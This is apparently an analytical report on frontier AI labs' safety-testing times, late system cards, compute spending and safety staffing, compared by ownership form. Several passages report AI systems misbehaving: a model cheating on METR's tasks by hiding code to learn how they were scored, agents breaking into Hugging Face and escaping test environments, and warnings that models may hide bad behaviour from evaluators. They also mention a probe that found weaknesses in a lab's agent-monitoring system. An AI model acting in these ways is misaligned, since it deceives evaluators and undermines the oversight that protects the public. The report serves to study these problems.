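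The fallback was a safeguard because it made a bad result much less damaging to the company. But the team also had to warn the advisory group that it would have little time to review the results. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future, which suggests that the company didn't consider one week ideal either.

The GPT-4o launch is strong evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, but weaker evidence that it did so to beat a competitor. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it may have wanted to get attention first, but the Post's sources blamed OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention Google. The nonprofit legally controlled OpenAI at the time, and nothing in the article suggests that a director questioned the schedule.

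The one-week figure also applies only to the preparedness tests. According to miclchen, outside testers looking for other problems had access to various versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before launch. The model's testing time could therefore be given as one week or about ten weeks, depending on which tests are counted.

The best-known report concerns OpenAI's o3. On 11 April 2025, five days before the launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the process. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one who thought OpenAI should have been more cautious than before.

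This report is better evidence of racing than the one about GPT-4o, because it includes a motive. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources believed OpenAI wanted to speed up its releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro less than three weeks earlier. This is only the sources' opinion, and OpenAI's leaders may have had other reasons.

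Two of the complaints were mostly about which models OpenAI tested, rather than how many days it spent testing them. One was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which a former technical employee called bad practice if the company then released a different model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The other complaint was about fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on a narrow subject. A tester might fine-tune a model on virology, for example, to find out how dangerous it would be if someone else did the same. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, weaker models. A lab that drops such a test reduces its precautions even if the remaining tests take as long as before.

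METR tested o3 for 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, or three weeks according to METR, which is longer than the headlines suggested. METR still considered this short and said it would expect higher scores if it had put more effort into drawing out the model's best performance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The system card gives no testing periods for the other outside testers, so some of them may well have had only a few days.

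OpenAI also gave METR about twice as long with o3 as with either of two earlier models, at the time when it was supposedly cutting tests to days. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and couldn't confidently say how capable the model was because it found so many failures that looked fixable. It received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's release in February 2025. The Financial Times' sources may have been thinking of internal tests, or comparing o3 with GPT-4. In either case, the fall from months to days had probably happened well before o3.

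### Whether automated tests explain the shorter times

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator. If software can do the same work much faster than experts, shorter testing may be just as thorough, and a lab that shortened its testing for that reason wouldn't be racing.

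METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a small example of how much staff time automation can save. METR had to check whether the model had cheated on any of 385 attempts at its tasks. An AI monitor flagged 27 attempts, so METR's staff had to read only those, and they confirmed that 14 were cheating. The same monitor caught 95% of the examples of cheating that METR already knew about. But about half of its 27 flags were wrong, so it couldn't have replaced the staff, and someone still had to repeat the tests after OpenAI found the bug.

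Automation saves less time when testers don't yet know what to look for. They can use a program to run thousands of known questions about pathogens on a model, but those questions may miss a danger nobody thought of. If testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, much of that time probably went into working out what to test.

An outsider could check OpenAI's claim that automation shortened its safety testing if the company published a list of the tests it ran on each model, with the running time and hours of human work for each. If the claim is true, the list should be as long as it was for GPT-4, with fewer hours for each test. Missing tests would suggest that OpenAI cut corners, and the fine-tuning tests are the obvious ones to check.

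A blind trial would be more convincing. An outside group could secretly train a model to have a dangerous skill or to behave badly in rare situations. OpenAI's testers would then have a week to test the model, and a second team would have two months to test it with slower methods. If both teams found the problem about equally often over several trials, the shorter test would be good enough, at least for problems of that kind. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison like this.

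Another innocent explanation for shorter tests is that labs now release smaller improvements more often, and a small improvement may need less testing than a large one. METR took this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it treated as a minor step beyond the already examined GPT-5. It also estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months if progress stayed on trend. METR measured capability by the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max managed tasks of about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and METR's worst-case estimate for April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours. METR judged that even a model that managed 20-hour tasks would not be capable enough to cause the kinds of catastrophe it was studying. That safety margin makes it reasonable to test each new model for less time.

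But METR's estimate assumed no breakthrough and relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified. A lab that makes many small releases can also end up with a model very different from the last one anyone examined thoroughly.

Competition could affect how much time a lab spends on safety testing even if automation works as well as OpenAI claims. When a lab's tests get faster, it can launch sooner or use the weeks it saves to run more tests. A lab with no close rivals has less reason to launch sooner.

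### How long outside evaluators have had

Outsiders can collect testing times for several models only from what labs and evaluators state in their documents. The table gives a sample from 2025 and 2026. The figures for o3 come from OpenAI and METR, and those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR. The rest come from miclchen, who compiled them from system cards with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Pattern Labs tests their hacking skills, and SecureBio tests whether they have knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A dash in the table means that the information is missing.

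| Lab | Model | Evaluator | Stated period | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | Early |
| OpenAI | o3 (Apr 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Early |
| OpenAI | o3 (Apr 2025) | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, UK AISI, CAISI's predecessor | – | Early and final |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early and final |
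| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jun 2026) | METR | – | Final |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | About a week | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | Early |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | CAISI | One week | – |
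| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | CAISI | One week | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Apollo Research | – | Two pre-release versions |
| Google DeepMind | Models from 2025–26 | – | – | – |
| Meta | Models from 2025–26 | – | – | – |
| xAI | Models from 2025–26 | – | – | – |

Some evaluators had less time than the table suggests, because access isn't the same as time spent testing. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), neither UK AISI nor Apollo Research got a full week for its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's own words, this was "fairly short notice".

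The fairest way to look for compression is to compare the time one evaluator had with successive models from one lab. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5, starting on a Thursday, so about six were working days. Ten weeks later, it had three working days with Opus 4.6, half as many. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, so the shorter test also came when a rival was close. If UK AISI's working days were used to measure precaution, *R* would be 50%.

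That would count against the view that ownership form restrains racing, but it is a single comparison, and CAISI had one week with both models. Anthropic may also have thought an upgrade from Opus 4.5 needed less attention. Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI's plans were the reason, and neither UK AISI nor Anthropic has explained the difference.

The short schedule affected what outsiders learned. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo decided against giving a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. A mission-bound lab therefore released its best model without a result from one of its regular outside testers.

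The last three rows prevent a comparison with other forms of ownership. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to METR's published reports on particular models. The list includes OpenAI and Anthropic models that METR tested in partnership with the labs, and Chinese models that it tested without their developers' involvement. The list has no report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

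Outside groups do test those labs' models. METR has worked with both Google DeepMind and Meta on trial risk assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and that evaluators of any lab's models have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. In 2024 Google wrote that outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". If that is accurate, those groups had longer than most of the evaluators in the table, but the phrase is too vague to support a comparison.

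OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about testing time than the other three labs. This could be an effect of ownership form, but it could equally be an effect of their founders, many of whom knew the people who started these evaluation groups. The difference also means that an outsider who relies on published testing periods can find evidence of shortened testing only at the labs that publish them.

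None of the labs has promised outside evaluators a minimum amount of time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three labs' safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible". The wording is about equally loose at the two mission-bound labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and at Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet. Any of the three could cut an evaluator's time to a day without violating its policy.

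### When more days would not help

The number of days before launch may become a less informative measure of safety testing as models change. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual safeguards, which was better access than METR had to o3. But the model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it hid code in a trial answer to learn how METR would score the task. METR (2026) estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. An extra week would have helped only if METR could have used it to design tasks that were harder to cheat on.

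METR also warns that a model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, and thinks a test before release can't rule this out because an evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The two groups couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

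The three-week visit to Anthropic was a planned trial and the six-day visit to OpenAI was an investigation of an incident, so the difference in length doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in openness. Both chief executives have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If that happens, a lab could no longer reduce outside scrutiny just by launching a model a week earlier. Outsiders would have to watch for other signs of reduced scrutiny, such as refused requests for data.

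### Safety documents that came late

A lab can also launch a model on time and report its safety tests later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first system card, which Google calls a model card, 22 days later, on 16 April. The card was brief. Google explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental, although customers could already use it. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety document and published one six weeks later, on 20 August.

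Campaigners and researchers at other labs criticized these two delays. Ordinary companies are not the only ones to publish late, and the longest delay of the three was at OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic has generally published its system cards on launch day.

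| Model | Lab's ownership form at the time | Launch | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Division of a listed company | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | Privately held, founder-controlled company | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

A late document doesn't prove that the lab tested too little. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features at first, and outside testers kept working on the model until late June, so part of the delay may reflect tests OpenAI ran before releasing those features. xAI may have finished its tests before launching Grok 4 but not written them up. A lab can also publish a polished system card on launch day after only three days of outside testing.

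When a lab publishes its testing documents late, people outside the lab spend the first weeks, when many start to use the model, unable to tell what the lab tested or what it found. If a lab tended to publish late when responding to a competitor, that would be a sign of racing, but three cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Why leaks are a poor way to compare labs

Nearly all of the well-known press reports of shortened tests concern OpenAI. Newspapers can report a shortened test only if people who know about it are willing to talk, so these reports are not enough to conclude that OpenAI shortens its tests more than other labs.

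News stories based on leaks could give a misleading picture of which lab shortens its safety tests more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that Lab A shortens its tests twice a year, about 30 people know each time, and each has a 3% chance of telling a journalist. Lab B shortens its tests four times a year, but only eight people know each time, and each has a 1% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one person talks is about 60% each time at Lab A and 8% at Lab B. We would therefore expect about 1.2 stories a year about Lab A and 0.3 about Lab B, which is four times as many about Lab A even though it shortens its tests half as often.

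OpenAI probably resembles Lab A in several ways. It makes the best-known AI product, so journalists have strong reason to look for sources there. It also has many former employees who left over safety, such as Jan Leike, who wrote after the GPT-4o launch that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At xAI and DeepSeek, fewer people work on safety, so fewer would notice a shortened test or object to it. An absence of leaks from those labs is therefore little evidence that they test carefully.

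Legal agreements can also discourage employees from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises and said it wouldn't enforce them. People with no such agreement may also keep quiet. The Post's three sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

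The change at OpenAI also affects comparisons over time. The increase from three people in the Post's article to eight in the Financial Times' could reflect worse testing in 2025, but by then former employees also risked less by talking to reporters.

Staff may not know enough to report a problem. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Evaluators know more about their own tests, but they sign confidentiality agreements. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public material.

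Journalists' reports are good evidence that a lab shortened a particular test, especially when the lab confirms it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. But the number of reports about each lab is weak evidence of which lab shortens tests the most.

### The European and American yardsticks

Regulators have started to suggest how long testing should take, which gives outsiders a benchmark that doesn't depend on a lab's past practice. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

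In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. This makes the evaluators less likely to miss a danger or raise a false alarm. A longer period also takes up the lab's staff time and may delay the launch.

None of the stated periods in the table reaches 20 business days. The longest, METR's three weeks with o3, came before the Code. After the Code's publication, Anthropic gave UK AISI about a week with Sonnet 4.5, about six working days with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave METR two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5. These periods aren't necessarily breaches, since the Code applies the 20-day figure only to "most" risks and a lab's own staff may have tested for longer. But both mission-bound labs have signed the Code,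 and neither seems to normally give outside testers 20 business days.

Google and Mistral have also signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety, which is the part relevant here. Meta refused to sign. Meta and xAI are both founder-controlled, so signatures don't divide the labs neatly by ownership form.

The American standard is looser. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that this is down from 90 days and that the order calls the arrangement voluntary. Thirty days is about as long as the EU's four weeks, but it is a maximum, so a lab that gave the government two days would still be within the limit. The order also covers only models that reach a certain level of hacking ability on a classified test.

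The periods in the two standards end at different points. The American period ends when selected partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, while most periods in the table end at or shortly before public launch. Neither standard protects against what a lab's own staff do with a model during internal deployment.

Four weeks, or 20 business days, is long compared with the labs' current practice. Anthropic's median interval between major releases was 56 days in the first half of 2026, so testing of that length would take up half the interval. A lab could still release models just as often if it trained the next model while outsiders tested the current one, but it would have to finish each model earlier or launch it later. To give UK AISI 20 business days with Opus 4.6 before its 5 February launch, Anthropic would have had to provide a near-final version by 8 January.

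## How labs divide staff, computing power and money between growth and safety

A lab can keep its launch dates and testing times unchanged and still respond to a rival by moving people, chips and money from safety work to building more capable models. Compute growth and safety share should reveal this shift. Outsiders know far more about compute growth, because investors want to know what a lab will spend on chips but rarely ask about its safety spending.

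### Spending on computing power in 2025 and 2026

| Lab | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | About $750 billion through 2030 | Commitments (2025), projected spending (2026) |
| Anthropic | $7.3 billion | $18.8 billion in nine months | Computing and infrastructure expenses |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion, planned in February | Capital spending of the whole company |
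| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion, planned in January | Capital spending of the whole company |

Altman gave OpenAI's 2025 figure in a post that November. The 2026 projection and Anthropic's 2025 spending come from a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Anthropic's nine-month figure comes from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Alphabet and Meta announced their figures with their annual results, and Alphabet has since raised its plan.

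OpenAI's two figures cover different periods and different kinds of commitment, so the apparent halving is not evidence of a slowdown. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, roughly four times the 2025 figure. Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about twice as much as in 2025. Spending was therefore growing faster at Anthropic, the mission-bound lab, but from a much smaller base. The companies' accounting also differs. A company that buys chips counts their full cost as capital spending in the year of purchase, while one that rents, as Anthropic mostly does, records the cost gradually as the capacity becomes available.

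SpaceX's capital spending is the hardest to classify because it also pays for rockets and satellites, and because SpaceX's AI subsidiary, like Google, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Some of the growth in Alphabet's and SpaceX's data centres is therefore also Anthropic's, so adding up the labs' totals would count it twice.

### Reconciling the estimates of Anthropic's commitments

Press estimates of Anthropic's commitments for future computing power range from about $450 billion to about $800 billion, and an amended filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion. The estimates differ mainly in which contracts they include.

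| Total | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus | 7–10 years |
| More than $475 billion | Cloud agreements in the public S-1 | 7–10 years |
| At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a draft, including chip leases | About 10 years |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for later | 1–20 years for the agreements |
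| $782–807 billion | All the deals that the public S-1 names | 2026–2036 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended S-1 | About half by the end of 2030, much of the rest through 2045 |

The $475 billion matches the sum of six cloud deals: SpaceX ($120.5 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and two smaller providers, Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). The $450 billion that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal covers the same kind of agreement but comes from the earlier draft, when the Google and Microsoft deals were smaller.

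The $518 billion, from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, omits Nscale and Lambda but includes $161.2 billion for leasing chips from Broadcom and $20 billion for chips from AMD. Three additions turn it into the $782–807 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*:

- The Google, Microsoft and SpaceX deals grew by $52.9 billion between the draft and the public filing.
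- Nscale and Lambda add $85.9 billion.
- Anthropic has reserved Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125–150 billion.

The $542–567 billion estimate, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats from Fortune, also includes the reserved chips. The article dates the other $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at that time at about $55 billion. Anthropic therefore probably signed most of the agreements that make up the $417 billion later.

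Anthropic's first public S-1 left the total for its computing commitments blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the later total of $900.9 billion excludes $150–175 billion in deals without a fixed dollar commitment. Those deals probably include the reserved chips and the AMD contract. Without these two, Tom's Hardware's total falls to $637 billion, about $264 billion below Anthropic's. UA.News reports that around the end of September Anthropic began leasing capacity in data centres that partners will run for it. Such leases could account for much of the difference, and for payments that continue until 2045.

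The amount due soon is a better measure of pace than any of these totals. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its computing expenses were about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion a year, so it has committed to nearly doubling its spending. Anthropic owes about $450 billion by the end of 2030, compared with the $750 billion that OpenAI plans to spend by then. The real gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic's figure covers only contracts it has already signed, and thezvi expects Anthropic to need more.

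### Why compute growth is a weak sign of racing

Anthropic would have bought many of these chips even without rivals, because it needed them to serve its customers. Observer reports that total spending by the customers Anthropic tracks for this measure was about nine times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded the computing power it has. OpenAI also links computing power to demand, describing a cycle in which better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

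But Anthropic put most of its additional computing power into making better models rather than serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That rise accounts for about 70% of the total increase in computing spending. A racing lab would spend this way, but a lab with no close rival might too if it expected better models to earn more, so the breakdown doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

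The date of a spending increase is also a poor clue to whether a lab is reacting to a rival. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a jump in spending today may reflect a decision from the middle of 2025. About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. To detect a reaction, an outsider would need to know when each lab signed its contracts. The SpaceX deal may offer a small test in 2027, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March. If Anthropic gave up that capacity while a competitor was close, that would be some evidence of restraint, though a high price could also be the reason.

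More computing power doesn't reliably mean faster progress either. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. A lab in a hurry might well choose a smaller model that it can refine quickly, so training compute could fall while racing intensifies. METR's review of Anthropic ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration.

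A lab can slow down without spending less. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $600 billion in value in the two trading days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Shares recovered partly because he and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. The companies could keep buying chips and use them to serve customers or for safety work, so how they divide computing power matters more than the total.

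### The share of computing power that goes to safety

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week went to safety work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* dates that week to 13–20 July. About 12% of the computing power used for research led by AI systems went to safety work.

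Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

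A single week may also be unusual. Suppose safety projects use 6 of a lab's 100 units of computing power and a large training run uses 50. When the run ends, safety's share of the computing power in use rises from 6% to 12%, even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. The sample week also ended a day before OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so Anthropic's share may have changed since.

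*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in August and moved resources to safety. thezvi quotes Altman as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute". MIT Technology Review put the shift at 5 to 10% of OpenAI's computing power in September.

OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because it measures how much computing power OpenAI moved to safety, while Anthropic's measures the total share safety receives. If safety took 1% of OpenAI's computing power before and the company moved another 5%, the new share would be 6%, the same as Anthropic's. If safety already took 10% and OpenAI moved another 10%, the new share would be 20%. The two percentages may also have different bases, and 5% of all of a lab's computing power is more than 5% of what it uses for research. OpenAI was also pausing training at the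 time, so some of the chips it moved might otherwise have been idle.

Safety shares are also hard to compare because labs can classify monitoring differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much computing power OpenAI's new systems for monitoring its models use. For every 100 units of monitored work, the monitors would use about 20 more, or about a sixth of the combined total. A lab that counted monitoring as safety work could report a much larger safety share than one that counted it as part of ordinary operations. Anthropic also screens every action its research agents take, so this choice could easily affect a comparison of the two labs more than any real difference between them.

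### What counts as safety work

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, the use of people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Researchers originally developed the main technique to improve safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, and so easier to sell. Excluding those papers leaves 49.

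Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. They add that labs may keep safety research private, for instance because publishing it would help a competitor improve its models or help an attacker get around safeguards. A count of papers therefore favours labs that publish more of their safety research.

A lab's reported safety share depends heavily on which research counts as safety. For example, a hypothetical lab might use 5% of its computing power for research that only improves safety, 15% for work that improves safety and capability equally, and 80% for work that only improves capability. Its safety share would be 5% under Anthropic's rule, but 20% if every project with a safety benefit counted. If a rival caught up, the lab could halve its safety-only research, move the freed computing power to capability, and switch to the broader definition.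 Its reported share would then rise from 5% to 17.5%.

A trend at one lab under a fixed definition is therefore more useful for detecting racing than a comparison between labs. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. If it reports the safety share weekly and keeps the same definition, outsiders could check whether the share falls around a competitor's launch.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge and its safety teams

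In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, within days of GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and sources told Fortune that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

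The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI both when it made the pledge and when it dissolved the team, so this case counts against the idea that a mission-bound form protects safety resources by itself. Competition plausibly explains the change, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had overtaken GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The founders' view fits at least as well, because Sutskever had lost most of his influence after the board crisis.

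Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the company's staff who worked on long-term AI risks had left. That October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. In February 2026, it disbanded its mission alignment team and gave the members other roles, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

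In the most recent report, from August 2026, the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, telling The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

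When a lab closes a safety team, the members may continue their safety work under other managers. Spreading them across the company could help them notice problems sooner, although some of their new managers might have launch dates to meet. Headcounts from before and after each reorganisation would be much better evidence than the closure itself. A researcher's resignation is also ambiguous, since it may be a protest against the lab's priorities or a personal choice. Such protests have also happened outside OpenAI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives.

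### Anthropic's move of staff to safety projects

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and delaying its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users.

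Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. They must be a larger share of the technical staff, nearly 4% if, for example, half of the employees had technical jobs. Like the figure for OpenAI's computing power, this one measures a change and doesn't include the number of people who worked on safety before.

The new projects cover alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. This security work helps keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors, so a company that cared only about profit would pay for some of it too.

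Headcount is becoming a poorer measure of effort as AI does more of the work. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint. If Claude can take over much of the transferred staff's old work, Anthropic loses less capability research than it would have two years ago. The staff may also achieve more on safety with Claude's help. Safety's 12% share of AI-led research may become more important than headcount.

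OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources towards safety in the second half of 2026, while their models were close in ability. A strict version of the competition view would predict that such close rivals would move resources away from safety. The moves came after months of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, although Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's decision. Fear of accidents or regulation could have pushed labs under any form of ownership in the same direction, so attributing the moves to mission-bound ownership would require comparable figures from the other labs.

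### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Google DeepMind, a division of a listed company, was therefore adding safety researchers while OpenAI, under a nonprofit, was losing them. This fits poorly with the view that ownership form restrains racing, but growth rates don't show how large the team was or whether it grew faster than the rest of the lab.

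For Meta and xAI, outsiders have to rely on broader assessments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D. The two mission-bound labs came first, as the ownership view would predict. But the index grades policies, practices and openness, not the share of staff or chips a lab gives to safety, so a lab that explains its work well can score higher than an equally well-staffed lab that publishes little.

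### What the accounts omit

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times. It said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but gave no amount for safety. The public S-1 contains no safety budget either. Its research and development category combines the cost of making models safer with the cost of making them more capable.

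Tom's Hardware attributes $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic was spending very roughly $700 million a year on computing power for safety work, or about 4% of its total computing bill. The true figure could differ considerably, because some internal use isn't research and the 6% comes from a single week. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost for safety research that depends mostly on people.

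## Which labs have delayed or withheld models, and on what conditions

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next major training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of both companies, points out that OpenAI gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. A lab that didn't care about safety could make such a promise too, because it gives up nothing by making it. That lab would be much less willing to give up sales or market position, so a delay that sacrifices either is better evidence of concern for safety than a statement.

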